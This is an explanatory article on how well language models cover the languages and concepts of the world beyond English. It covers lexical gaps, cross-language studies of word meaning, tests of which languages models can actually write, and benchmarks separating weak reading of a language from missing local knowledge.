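# Building language models that cover the concepts of many languages, not only those of English

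## What it means for a model to cover the concepts of many languages

A language model is a computer program that calculates how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use language models to write answers by picking a likely next piece of text, adding it to what is already there, and repeating this until the answer is complete. Language models learn from written text, most of it in English and a handful of other languages common on the web. Even so, the leading models can now hold a conversation in more than a hundred languages. A model that writes good Swahili or Korean may or may not grasp the distinctions of meaning that Swahili and Korean speakers make, including those for which English has no word, so counting the languages a model can write is not enough to establish whether it covers their concepts.

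### How a model learns, and from which text

Before a model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Training has two stages. During pretraining, the model goes through a body of text that typically contains trillions of tokens and predicts the next token at each position. An algorithm compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to make that token slightly more likely. The model learns what words mean to the extent that this helps it predict text. It represents each word as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and words with similar uses end up with similar lists. Post-training then uses far less material (sample answers, ratings of answers, and tasks whose results a program can check) to turn the text predictor into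 an assistant that follows instructions. Most of what the model learns about a given language comes from pretraining, so the make-up of the pretraining text matters a great deal.

Most training text comes from the web, where languages are unevenly represented. English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026), while the languages of low- and middle-income countries have a small presence online even when hundreds of millions of people speak them. Wikipedia, which is commonly used as training text, has the same problem. *Tackling Language Modelling Bias in Support of Linguistic Diversity* (Bella, Helm and colleagues, 2024) compares the number of speakers of various languages with the number of Wikipedia articles in each, as of February 2023. English had about 6.6 million articles for more than a billion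 speakers, while Bengali had 135,000 for some 300 million. Swahili, with 80 million speakers, had 76,000 articles, slightly fewer than Breton, which has 200,000 speakers and the institutional support available to a minority language in western Europe. Researchers have added to the imbalance by concentrating on English. By a count that Bella and colleagues cite, 83% of the papers at the main computational linguistics conference between 2013 and 2021 dealt with English, either explicitly or by default.

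Specialists call a language well-resourced if it has much digital text and other data to train on, and low-resource if it has little. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), the usual reference for the grades in between, sorts about 2,500 languages into six classes by how much raw text and labelled data they have. It measures raw text by the number of Wikipedia pages in a language. Labelled data is data that people have annotated for a task such as translation or question answering, and the paper measures it by the number of entries in two large catalogues.

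| Class | Name | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | Dahalo, Warlpiri, Bora | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | Cherokee, Fijian, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | Zulu, Lao, Irish | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | Indonesian, Ukrainian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | The Underdogs | Russian, Vietnamese, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
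| 5 | The Winners | English, Spanish, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

Class 0 languages have almost no text online for pretraining. The scheme is rough, since it counts each dataset as one unit whatever its size and its figures are more than six years old, but researchers still sort their results by these classes. The scheme also leaves out more than half of the world's languages. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) identifies 6,420 distinct languages in Ethnologue, a yearly catalogue of living languages, and many of them are endangered and have few speakers.

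The languages in the neglected classes matter for their grammar as well as their number of speakers. Joshi and colleagues examined a database of structural features, such as word order and the forms of negation, and found that 549 of its 1,139 feature values occur in languages of classes 0 to 2 and in none of the better-supported ones. A model trained only on well-resourced languages therefore has no examples of almost half of these values in its training data.

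### Three goals under one word

People who ask for more "diverse" models may want different things. Some want better language coverage, which is how many languages a model can read and write, and how well. Others want better conceptual coverage, which is how well a model can understand and use the distinctions of meaning that each language makes, including those that English lacks. Others want more output diversity, which is how much a model's answers to the same request differ.

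A model can improve on one of these without improving on the others. It might write fluent Korean while treating every Korean word as a label for its nearest English equivalent. Its language coverage would then be good but its conceptual coverage poor. Another model might explain in English what an untranslatable Japanese word means and still be unable to write a decent letter in Japanese. A developer can raise output diversity by making the model choose less likely continuations more often, but this produces ten different English poems instead of ten similar ones without teaching the model anything about other languages.

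Similar outputs are also hard to interpret as evidence about concepts. *Semantic convergence in culturally loaded text translation by Large Language Models* (May 2026) compares several models' English translations of the Four Books, the core texts of Confucianism. For sentences built around 20 Confucian concepts, the average similarity between the models' translations ranged from 0.734 to 0.802, and it was highest for terms with settled English equivalents, such as *ren* (benevolence) and *yi* (righteousness). The paper measures agreement between models, whereas output diversity concerns repeated answers from one model, but the same difficulty applies to both. Similar translations may all be right, or they may all lose the same distinction, and the similarity score can be high in either case.

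### Lexical gaps, and the words for rice

Defining conceptual coverage requires an account of what languages have and lack. Bella and colleagues offer one in their definition of linguistic diversity. Two languages exhibit this diversity when one has a construct that expresses an idea concisely and the other has none, so that speakers of the other must express the idea by other means, if they can express it at all. The term "construct" deliberately covers grammar as well as vocabulary. In many Native American and Australasian languages, for example, a speaker cannot say "mother" or "head" as a free-standing word, but must use a form that includes the possessor, such as "my mother" or "your head".

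Linguists call a missing word a lexical gap. Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026), in *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*, define it as a concept that has no single-word equivalent in the other language, even if a phrase can express it. Their examples are German *Schadenfreude*, joy at another's misfortune, and Japanese *komorebi*, sunlight filtering through trees. Some earlier researchers count a gap only where the language also lacks a fixed phrase. Jung and colleagues prefer the single-word test because it spares them from judging which phrases are fixed. However, their test counts many gaps that cause speakers little difficulty. "Sunlight through trees" is clear English, and English writers have borrowed *schadenfreude*. A lexical gap is therefore evidence that a language lacks a short, conventional label for an idea, but not that its speakers lack the idea.

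Lexical gaps cause problems when a translator, human or machine, has to pick one word and every available word is too specific or too general. English has an everyday word for rice, cooked or uncooked, but no single word for uncooked rice. Swahili has *mchele* for uncooked rice and *wali* for cooked rice, but no word for rice in general. Japanese likewise separates *kome* (米), the uncooked grain, from *gohan*, the cooked dish. Bella and colleagues report that a machine translation system translated "This rice is tasty" into Swahili as *Mchele huu ni kitamu*, which means "This raw rice is tasty".

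The problem gets worse when English serves as a pivot, an intermediate language for translating between two others, because the translation can lose a distinction that both of those languages make. Swahili and Japanese, for example, each have separate words for raw and cooked rice. But if a system translates the Swahili *mchele* (raw rice) into Japanese by way of "rice", the English word doesn't indicate whether to choose *kome* (raw) or *gohan* (cooked).

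Bella and colleagues measured the cost of a pivot in multilingual lexical databases, which are dictionaries that link the words of many languages through a common list of meanings. They took 32 concepts from six domains in which languages differ a good deal, together with the words that nine languages have for them and the gaps where a language has none. They then worked out what share of the correct links each database could represent even if someone filled it in completely. The first version of the Open Multilingual Wordnet admits only meanings for which English has a word. It could represent 68% of the links for English and 49 to 51% for the Asian languages. IndoWordNet uses Hindi as its pivot, and it favoured Indian languages (75 to 76%) over the others (59 to 68%). To put one number on the unevenness, Bella and colleagues divide the standard deviation of a system's scores across languages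 by their mean:

*b* = σ / μ

The value of *b* is 0.120 for the English-based database and 0.023 for its successor, whose list of meanings is not based on any particular language. More data would not have fixed the first version, because the problem was its list of permitted meanings. A language model has no such fixed list, and only experiments on models can show whether English plays a similar role inside them.

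*Language Diversity* (Bella, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) describes a database with a different design, the Universal Knowledge Core, which records the gaps explicitly. A concept can enter the common list as soon as any one language has a word for it, and each language's dictionary can mark the concept as missing. By early 2024 the database held about 39,000 gaps from 744 languages. The true total must be far larger, because only 7% of the dictionaries contain more than a thousand words, and the compilers have looked for gaps mainly where linguists expect them, in domains such as kinship and colour.

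### How far word meanings differ

A word can also have an accepted translation and still differ from it slightly in meaning. English speakers hear "impressed" as plainly positive, while Italians rate *impressionato* less favourably. Such differences help decide between two views of vocabulary. On the universalist view, people everywhere form much the same concepts and languages supply the labels. On the relative view, a vocabulary is a set of categories that a culture has worked out over time and that children learn along with the language. Both views allow for words like "fjord" and "sabbath" that some languages lack, but only the universalist view implies that everyday words such as "dog", "sad" and "branch" should match closely from one language to the next.

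Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, tested this on 1,010 everyday meanings in 41 languages, or 781 pairs of languages. Their method assumes that the company a word keeps reveals its meaning. For each language they took word embeddings computed from its Wikipedia. Given a concept and a pair of languages *i* and *j*, they found the 100 words closest to the concept's word in *i*, translated those neighbours into *j*, and checked whether the neighbours stood in the same relation to the concept's word there. The correlation between the two sets of similarities gives a score for that direction. They then ran the comparison the other way and averaged the two:

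*a* = ½ (*r*<sub>i→j</sub> + *r*<sub>j→i</sub>)

For instance, "colourful" (similarity 0.55), "love" (0.53) and "delicate" (0.51) are among the closest neighbours of English "beautiful". Their French counterparts are much less similar to *beau* (0.22, 0.32 and 0.20), which lowers the score.

Embeddings are noisy, so even identical meanings would not score a perfect 1. For comparison, Thompson and colleagues measured English against English, using two different bodies of text, and got an average of 0.53. Across languages, number words, words for time such as "day" and "week", and names for close relatives scored high, at 0.49 to 0.84. "Food" scored 0.42, "dog" 0.37, "sad" 0.32, "water" 0.28, "move" 0.14, and "feather" and "branch" 0.12. Whether a word was concrete or abstract made no significant difference, which fits poorly with the universalist view, since people everywhere can see concrete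 things such as branches.

Thompson and colleagues give two reasons to think that low scores reflect more than bad measurement. First, their scores agree moderately with human judgments of translation quality (a correlation of 0.33 for 201 Dutch and English word pairs, and 0.60 when the pairs are averaged by domain). Second, the mismatches follow a pattern that random error would not produce. Languages whose speakers have more similar cultures, measured on 92 non-linguistic traits such as marriage customs and farming methods, have better-aligned vocabularies, even after allowing for geographical distance and shared linguistic ancestry. However, culture, history and geography together explain about 36% of the variation, and some of the rest is surely noise.

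*Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (Jackson, Watts and colleagues, 2019) studies emotion words through colexification, the linguists' term for one word covering two concepts. *From Text to Thought*, an article on language analysis in psychology, gives the examples of English "funny", which covers "humorous" and "odd", and Russian *ruka*, which covers "arm" and "hand". Such overlaps tend to arise where speakers find two ideas similar. Persian has one word for grief and regret, while a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, has one word for grief and anxiety.

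Jackson and colleagues gathered overlaps of this kind from 2,474 languages, drew a network of 24 emotion concepts for each of 20 language families, and used an algorithm to divide each network into clusters. They then measured how closely the clusters of each pair of families agreed, on an index where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The average was 0.09 for emotions and 0.35 for colour concepts, which they included as a comparison. Because sparse networks can artificially lower the index, they repeated the calculation using only the comparisons that exceeded chance, and the averages rose to 0.22 and 0.41. Anxiety is close to fear in the Tai-Kadai family of Southeast Asia and close to grief and regret in the Austroasiatic family. Some Austronesian languages use one word for pity and love.

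In the same data, the clusters in every language family that the researchers could analyse depended mainly on whether a feeling is pleasant or unpleasant and on how much it arouses the body. Languages differ in how they group feelings within those limits. The figure of 0.09 probably overstates the differences in actual use, since a dictionary lists rare and obsolete senses beside common ones. Thompson and colleagues found that overlap data of this type predict human judgments of translation much less well than embeddings do.

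A third group studied how whole areas of vocabulary relate to one another. In 2023 Lewis, Cahill and colleagues, in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, compared 35 languages using their Wikipedias and 38,500 essays that native speakers of those languages had written in English for the TOEFL, a test for foreign learners. Because all the essays were in English and covered the same 28 topics, differences between the groups could not come from faulty word lists or from the grammar of the mother tongue. Lewis and colleagues sorted words into clusters by meaning and compared the distances between words across all 595 pairs of languages. Distances within a cluster agreed better across languages than distances between clusters, by 0.058 on the correlation scale in the essays and 0.038 in Wikipedia. Relative to the spread of the data, the effect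 is large in the essays and modest in Wikipedia. Speakers of all these languages group foods with foods and body parts with body parts, but they differ more in how closely they associate family with food, or religion with music.

Lewis and colleagues contradict the earlier work on one point, finding that concrete words vary less than abstract ones. They attribute the disagreement to method, since they sampled 10,000 words across the vocabulary and compared all of them with one another, while Thompson and colleagues used a fixed list and looked only at each word's nearest neighbours. Their explanation is plausible, but the larger sample also has a weakness, because Google Translate supplied the equivalents for the Wikipedia half of the study.

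All three studies start from concepts that have a word in most of the languages concerned, so they leave out lexical gaps and measure only differences between words that have counterparts. The two embedding studies also need a sizeable Wikipedia for each language, which rules out nearly every language in class 0, so evidence about meaning is scarcest for the languages in which models are likely to be weakest.

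### The case that meanings are shared

A universalist can accept most of these numbers and deny that they matter. People have the same senses and live in much the same world, and translation works well enough for trade, science and novels. On this view, languages differ in usage and association but share the underlying concepts. A model that has learned its concepts from English would then need only new labels for them, and covering a language would be enough to cover its concepts. Work on multilingual systems has often assumed something like this.

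The best recent evidence for the view comes from brain scans. In *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025) used scans of people listening to an audiobook of *The Little Prince* in their own language (49 in English, 35 in Mandarin Chinese and 29 in French). They also used three language models of the same design, each trained on only one of the three languages. For each listener, they fitted a formula that predicts brain activity from the model's embeddings of the story. A formula fitted to an English listener and the English model also predicted the activity of French and Chinese listeners at the same points in the story. It predicted activity well in nearly the same brain regions within and across languages, and accuracy fell most clearly across languages in areas that process the sounds of speech.

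The three models also arranged sentences in partly similar ways. After Zada and colleagues rotated one model's embeddings to line up with another's, the embeddings of matching sentences correlated more strongly than those of untrained models, by 0.054 in the first layer of processing and 0.154 in the later middle layers. Each model had developed its arrangement just by predicting text in its own language.

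This is good evidence that people, and to some degree models, share the gist of a story whatever its language, but it is less direct evidence about fine distinctions. The three audiobooks are translations of one text, so their content was bound to match, and averaging over whole sentences blurs the differences between near-equivalent words found in the vocabulary studies. Listeners would follow a story about dinner equally well whether or not their language has separate words for raw and cooked rice. A correlation of 0.154 also leaves plenty of room for differences, and all three languages are well-resourced.

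How similar languages look depends on how finely their word meanings are described. Fu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate*, compared about a thousand concepts in 53 languages using several kinds of description. One placed each word on 13 broad dimensions that brain research has linked to meaning, including colour, taste, touch, number, emotion and social life. Another used each word's 100 nearest neighbours, much as Thompson and colleagues had done. The average similarity between languages, on a transformed correlation scale, was 0.63 with the broad dimensions and 0.33 with the neighbours. The same data could therefore support either side of the argument. The languages still differed on the broad dimensions, and those differences were associated with the climates where the languages are spoken, even after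 accounting for culture, distance and linguistic ancestry.

So the universalist is right about some parts of the vocabulary but not others. Words for numbers, dates and units of time differ little in meaning across languages, presumably because a counting system or a calendar fixes the relations between them. Names for the closest relatives also align well, though terms for more distant relatives are a well-known source of lexical gaps. Colour terms align much better than emotion terms. All the language families in the data share the broad outlines of emotion, but not the categories within them. Verbs and prepositions align worse than most other kinds of word. *Beyond the Benchmarks*, a discussion of how computers represent word meaning, gives the example of English "on", for which Dutch speakers must choose between *op* for stable support and *aan* for tenuous support. Words for food and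 drink fall in between, but their alignment follows cultural similarity more closely than that of any other domain Thompson and colleagues examined (a correlation of 0.29). The evidence on abstract words is mixed.

Text in additional languages therefore has little to teach a model about arithmetic or the days of the week. It should add most on feelings, everyday actions, spatial relations, food, and the associations between different areas of life. Learning new words for English concepts would be a poor way for a model to cover these topics, though it would work well for arithmetic and the days of the week.

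### Incidental multilingualism and multilingualism by design

Hardly any of today's models were designed with such distinctions in mind. Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, call this incidental multilingualism, meaning ability in many languages that arises as a side effect of other decisions, above all the decision to train on as much web text as possible. They trace it to multilingual BERT, a 2018 model trained on the Wikipedias of about a hundred languages with one shared set of tokens. It could apply a skill learned from examples in one language to others, but it did much better in well-resourced languages than in low-resource ones. The large chatbot models inherited both traits. Their developers collected web text in many languages, and the models learned each language in proportion to how much of it the text contained.

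As an alternative, Mukherjee and colleagues propose multilingualism by design, in which developers aim from the start for a model that performs well across languages and cultures, and plan its data, training, evaluation and release accordingly. Their paper is a position paper, and no large system yet fully fits the description. The closest example they cite is Aya, a project by the company Cohere whose training examples deliberately cover more than a hundred languages. A later Aya model covers only 23 languages so that it can handle each one better.

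The central difficulty is sharing what a model learns across languages while preserving the distinctions each language makes. If a model represents all languages in the same way, what it learns from abundant English text helps it in Swahili, where text is scarce. But too much sharing erases distinctions, so that *mchele* (uncooked rice) and *wali* (cooked rice) both become "rice". Representing the languages separately preserves these distinctions, but then the model can learn Swahili only from Swahili text. Mukherjee and colleagues think that careful design can reduce this trade-off, though they admit that developers have little principled guidance on how much to share. They argue that developers should at least choose a target before they start training.

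## Measuring which languages and which local facts a model handles

A developer who sets a target for language coverage also needs a way to tell whether a model has reached it. Mukherjee and colleagues report that no major developer publishes a complete official list of supported languages, which would be the obvious place to start. They also note that "supporting" a language can mean that a model names it when asked what it supports, can write in it, or can do useful work in it. A model that does one of these may not do the others. For example, a model with excellent Spanish and Portuguese may follow instructions in Mirandese, a related minority language of Portugal, but write it badly.

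### What models list and what they can do

In May 2026, Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether five models could write in the languages they listed as supported. They asked each model which languages it supports, wording the question in 20 ways. Some wordings were direct, while one presented the list as information for a procurement decision. They then had the model write a sentence in every language it had listed and ran each sentence through GlotLID, a program that identifies the language of a text.

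| Model | Listed at least once | Of these, confirmed | Listed every time | Of these, confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 187 | 134 | 28 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 187 | 140 | 38 | 33 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 183 | 134 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 41 | 35 | 7 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 18 | 17 | 9 | 9 |

The answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. Llama 4 Maverick listed 183 languages over the 20 answers, but only English appeared in all of them. The lists also left out languages that the models could handle. Albanian is missing from the confirmed list for Claude Opus 4.6, yet the model correctly translated the Albanian for "I love you". Llama 4 Maverick answered "no" when asked whether it could write or speak Welsh, then correctly translated a Welsh sentence. This is not quite a contradiction, because translating out of a language is easier than writing it, but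 a user who believed the "no" would not have known that the model could translate from Welsh.

The next tests used tasks in 203 languages: writing a very short story, holding a conversation with a language learner, translating to and from English, and writing Python code from a description. The researchers explicitly allowed the models to decline, but the models typically attempted more than 94% of the tasks, and often more than 98%. Many of the attempts were poor. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the best code, with 85.5% of its programs working, compared with 59.4% for Qwen 3.5. GPT-5.4 led in translation, scoring 45 out of 100 into English and 35 from English on a measure of overlap with a reference translation. Speakers of low-resource languages therefore tend to get a bad answer when a refusal would have served them better.

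The differences between models were largest in the languages with the least text. In a separate test of longer writing in 141 languages, all five models nearly always wrote in the requested language when it was well-resourced. In class 0 of the scheme by Joshi and colleagues, the least-resourced group, the share of texts in the right language ranged from 70% for Llama 4 Maverick to 89% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the model that had listed the fewest languages. These percentages measure only which language a text is in, so a nonsensical story in the right language would count as a success.

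Even a model's ability to write in the language requested can depend on the task. *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data* (2026) reports how often a Gemini model and the older GPT-4o Mini did so. For Hausa, a major language of West Africa, the Gemini model's rate was 89% and GPT-4o Mini's was 100%. For Fongbe, a much smaller language of Benin, the rates were 63% and 53%. The Gemini model's rate for Fongbe ranged from 12% for dialogues to 100% for writing under set constraints, so a list that marks Fongbe only as supported or unsupported would be inaccurate.

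All these figures depend on GlotLID, which makes mistakes. Mukherjee and colleagues ran it on ten samples of known origin in each of 201 languages, and it gave exactly the right code for 81.4% of the samples. The model may therefore have correctly written some of the languages that dropped out of the confirmed lists. A general-purpose language model would have been a worse detector. In tests for *CommonLID* (2026), GlotLID scored 90.6 out of 100 on African languages and GPT-5 scored 66.6, on a measure that penalises both missed texts and wrong labels.

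### Four kinds of knowledge

If a model gives a wrong answer in Hausa, it may have misread the Hausa, or it may never have learned the fact. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, to tell these cases apart. It has more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions from 86 countries in 91 languages, 32 of them African. The questions come from school and university exams, professional certificates, and licensing tests such as those for driving. Native speakers checked that the questions had been extracted correctly from the original documents. Every question also has an English translation, so a model can be tested on it in both languages.

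The benchmark divides the questions by how the right answer relates to a place.

| Kind of knowledge | What defines it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Region-agnostic | The answer is the same everywhere | Mathematics, physical laws |
| Region-conditional | The answer changes from place to place | Speed limits, voting ages |
| Region-anchored | A fixed fact about a place, well documented in English | Major wars, famous people |
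| Region-embedded | A fixed fact about a place, found mainly in local sources | Traditional instruments, regional cooking |

GPT-5.5 sorted the questions into these categories, and two people independently labelled a sample of 100 to check its work. The model matched a person's label 79.5% of the time on average, about as often as the two people matched each other (76%), so the category boundaries are somewhat fuzzy for people as well as for the model. Both people were AI specialists working from the English translations, and someone from the region might well disagree with both them and the model.

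### Reading one row of the results

Romanou and colleagues tested four commercial models and twenty open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest in-language accuracy (accuracy on questions asked in their original language), at 79.7%. Its results are below, in percent, with every language weighted equally.

| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Region-agnostic | Region-conditional | Region-anchored | Region-embedded |
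|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original language | 81.1 | 77.7 | 86.4 | 75.2 |
| English translation | 75.5 | 69.7 | 81.7 | 63.3 |
| Difference | 5.6 | 8.0 | 4.7 | 11.9 |

In the original language, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 11.2 points lower on embedded facts than on anchored ones. The drop averaged 14.5 points for the four commercial models and 14.4 for the open-weight models. One would expect such a drop if models learn mostly from English text. But some of it may come from the labelling. GPT-5.5 judged whether English reference works cover each fact, and it was presumably more likely to label a fact as embedded if it did not recognise it. If so, the embedded facts would include more of the questions that language models find hard.

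Gemini 3.5 Flash also did better in the original language in every column, including mathematics and science, where local knowledge cannot be the reason. A likely cause is that translation damaged some questions. GPT-5.5 made the English versions, and nobody checked all of them. The largest subject in the benchmark is language and linguistics, with 28,000 questions, and a question about Persian grammar may make little sense in English. Gemini's lead in the original language was 11.9 points in the embedded column and 5.6 in the region-agnostic column, a difference of 6.3 points. For the other three commercial models, the difference was between 5.2 and 7.9 points. This suggests that the models recall local facts more easily in the local language, although translation may also do more harm to the name of a dish than to a physics problem.

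On all the region-specific questions together (every kind except region-agnostic), the four commercial models scored 4.3 to 9.7 points higher in the original language than in English. Eighteen of the twenty open-weight models scored higher in English, by up to 11 points. Romanou and colleagues also tested each combination of model and language separately, because averages could hide a few extreme languages. Of the 210 combinations with a statistically significant difference for the commercial models, 208 favoured the original language. For the open-weight models, 674 of 855 favoured English. The English translations must therefore be usable on the whole, since weaker models gain more from avoiding an unfamiliar language than they lose to translation errors.

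### Weak language or missing knowledge

Because a model attempts each question in two languages, there are four possible outcomes. The next table gives the percentage of region-specific questions with each outcome for Gemini 3.5 Flash and for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. The last column shows what a model would score by picking one of the four answer options at random.

| Outcome | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 8B | Random guessing |
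|---|---|---|---|
| Right in both | 65 | 20 | 6 |
| Right only in the original language | 14 | 13 | 19 |
| Right only in English | 4 | 24 | 19 |
| Wrong in both | 17 | 43 | 56 |

Guessing produces many answers that are right in only one language, so the 13% in the Llama column is weak evidence of knowledge that the model can reach only in the original language. The imbalance in the Gemini column is more informative, since guessing should produce equally many such answers in each language. Multiple choice also sometimes lets a model eliminate the wrong options without knowing the fact, which it cannot do when a user asks an open question.

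The answers that are right only in English need an explanation. The model evidently has the fact (or guessed well), but it may read the original language poorly in general, or it may have particular trouble retrieving regional facts in that language. Romanou and colleagues separate the two with a difference-in-differences, a method that subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change of interest. Here the comparison group is the region-agnostic questions, which require reading the language but no local knowledge:

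Δ = *D*<sub>spec</sub> − *D*<sub>agn</sub>

*D* is the share of a model's correct English answers that turn wrong when the question is in the original language. *D*<sub>spec</sub> is this share for region-specific questions, such as those on local history, and *D*<sub>agn</sub> is the share for region-agnostic ones, such as those on science. For Llama 3.1 8B they were 57.5% and 54.2%, a difference (Δ) of 3.3 percentage points. The model therefore lost almost as large a share of its correct answers on region-agnostic questions as on region-specific ones.

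Across all the models, Δ ranged from −1.5 to 5.8 points. When an open-weight model answers a question about a regional fact correctly in English but not in Yoruba, its general weakness in Yoruba is therefore usually enough to explain the difference. The method assumes that regional questions are no harder to read than the others. But a history question can depend on a rare word, while a physics problem consists largely of numbers and standard terms, so even the small remaining gap could be a language effect.

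Larger models answer more questions correctly, but size does not clearly close the gap between languages. To test this, Romanou and colleagues fitted a formula to the region-agnostic answers of open-weight models with up to about 70 billion parameters. Without its extra terms for model family, language and individual question, it reads:

log odds of a right answer = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub> log *P* + β<sub>2</sub> *c* + β<sub>3</sub> *c* log *P*

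*P* is the number of parameters, with log *P* measured from its average, and *c* is 1 for the original language and 0 for English. The estimate for β<sub>1</sub> was 0.43, so accuracy rises with size. The estimate for β<sub>2</sub> was −0.37, so for a model of average size, asking in the original language instead of English cuts the odds of a right answer by about 31%. A positive β<sub>3</sub> would mean that the gap shrinks as models get larger. Its estimate was 0.08, with a plausible range from −0.21 to 0.45, so the gap could narrow considerably with size or widen. The comparison excludes the commercial models because their developers do not publish parameter counts.

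Size made almost no difference for Apertus, an open model deliberately trained on many languages. In-language accuracy was 38.0% for the version with 8 billion parameters and 38.5% for the one with 70 billion.

### Facts that models lack in any language

Questions that models get wrong in both languages are the most likely to reveal missing knowledge. Romanou and colleagues looked for region-anchored and region-embedded questions on which 23 models, taken together, did no better than chance in either language. These made up 13.6% of the total. The share varied widely by country and was 34% for Ghana and 30% for Nigeria, each with thousands of questions.

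Most of the 23 models are small, so one or two of the best may get these facts right even though the group as a whole does not. Some of the questions may also be faulty. In about half of the Ghanaian and Nigerian cases, the models did significantly worse than chance, which happens when many of them choose the same wrong option. This could reflect a shared misconception or an error in the answer key.

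Scores for single languages need similar care. In Oromo, one of the largest languages of Ethiopia, no model exceeded 27%, where guessing gives 25%. That could be because there is little Oromo text to learn from. But the best score in Galician was only 32%, and Galician is so close to Portuguese that leading models are very unlikely to have struggled to read it. Unusually hard or badly extracted questions seem a more likely cause. Romanou and colleagues warn against comparing languages or countries, because each set comes from different exams. Comparing models within a language is safer. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the best score in 55 of the 91 languages, and the top model's lead was statistically significant in only 8 of the others.

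A single score for a language can also hide differences between the regions that use it. Averaged over the models, asking in Chinese rather than English raised accuracy by 3.6 points on questions from mainland China but lowered it by 1.2 points on questions from Hong Kong.

### Newer models and translated tests

All four commercial models in the benchmark now have successors, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has no section on languages. *Multilingual support*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, reports that Claude Fable 5.2's score in Yoruba is 98.5% of its score in English, and in Swahili and Bengali 99.2%. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 reaches 87.0% in Yoruba. Progress has been fast, since the best figure for Yoruba on an earlier version of the page was 78.9%, though with a somewhat different set of translations.

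These results and the ones from local exams can both be right, because they measure different things. The Anthropic figures come from Global-MMLU, which extends MMLU, a well-known English exam set, to 42 languages. OpenAI's version, MMMLU, covers 14 languages besides English. MMLU's questions reflect American sources, and translation keeps their content, so a Yoruba version includes a question about a Yoruba festival only if the original does. *LAG-MMLU* (2025) points out that translated questions may still concern American law or customs, and that they miss knowledge specific to the region where people speak the language.

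Better translation would not help with this. Anthropic says professional human translators produced MMMLU, while Romanou and colleagues list it as machine-translated, but the questions are the same either way. Translated tests are useful for comparing languages because their content is identical in each one, so a difference in scores must come from the language or the translation, much as with the region-agnostic questions above. The Yoruba score is therefore good evidence that Claude Fable 5.2 can read and reason about exam questions in Yoruba, but not that it knows about Yoruba life. A developer who relied only on such tests could believe the work was finished without having measured that local knowledge.

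### Kazakh, Mongolian and automatic graders

Open-ended questions avoid some of the problems of multiple choice, but someone has to grade the answers. For *Left Behind*, Beibitkhan (2026) wrote 50 questions in English, Kazakh and Mongolian and put them to eight models. Thirty covered general facts, reasoning and technical subjects, and twenty covered Kazakh and Mongolian culture. An answer could earn up to two points each for accuracy, fluency and completeness. The scores below are percentages of the maximum.

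| Models | English | Kazakh | Mongolian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five trained mainly on English | 92.2 | 88.2 | 87.3 |
| Qwen3 and DeepSeek V3.2, with much Chinese | 91.2 | 79.2 | 75.3 |
| Aya Expanse, built for many languages | 82.3 | 15.7 | 4.7 |
| All eight | 90.7 | 76.9 | 74.0 |

Beibitkhan emphasises the overall gaps of 13.8 points for Kazakh and 16.7 for Mongolian, but without one model, Aya Expanse, they shrink to about 6 and 8 points. Aya Expanse often wrote in Kyrgyz, a close relative of Kazakh, and any answer in the wrong language received no points for fluency. The model was designed to be multilingual, but the claim that it covers more than a hundred languages cites a paper about an earlier Aya model. The result may therefore only show what happens when a model has to write a language it was not designed for.

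Beibitkhan also had the models translate each question into English, answer it in English and translate the answer back. This lowered the scores of the five English-first models by about a point. It raised the scores of Qwen3 and DeepSeek by 2.2 points in Kazakh and 4.3 in Mongolian, so translation helped the models that were weaker in the original language.

The paper also warns of a "fluency illusion", in which models write smoothly while getting facts wrong. Its averages fall only slightly less for fluency than for accuracy, but they include the zeros for Aya Expanse. Aya Expanse's total in Mongolian is so low that the other seven models must have averaged at least 98% for fluency. Either those seven write nearly flawless Mongolian, or the grading was lenient. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did most of the grading using a sheet of reference answers, which helps in checking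 facts but not in judging whether a Mongolian sentence sounds natural.

Researchers seldom check how well model graders work in languages like these. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines 33 papers that used a language model to evaluate text in multilingual or low-resource settings. In 23 of them, researchers compared the model's verdicts with human or other trusted judgments in at least one language, but that language was sometimes English. One team built a dialogue grader for five languages and validated it only on English. Eight papers report no such comparison, and in three of those the model graded text in low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yoruba.

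According to the survey, Fu and Liu tested how consistent model graders are across 25 languages and found an average agreement of about 0.3, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Consistency was especially poor in low-resource languages, and neither larger models nor multilingual training directly improved it. Hada and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to give higher marks than people did when people disagreed with each other, especially in lower-resource languages and those with non-Latin scripts. A grader with that bias would make a model look better than it is in the languages where it is weakest. None of the 33 papers covers an Indigenous language of the Americas or a language of the Pacific Islands, so there is no record of the bias in those languages.

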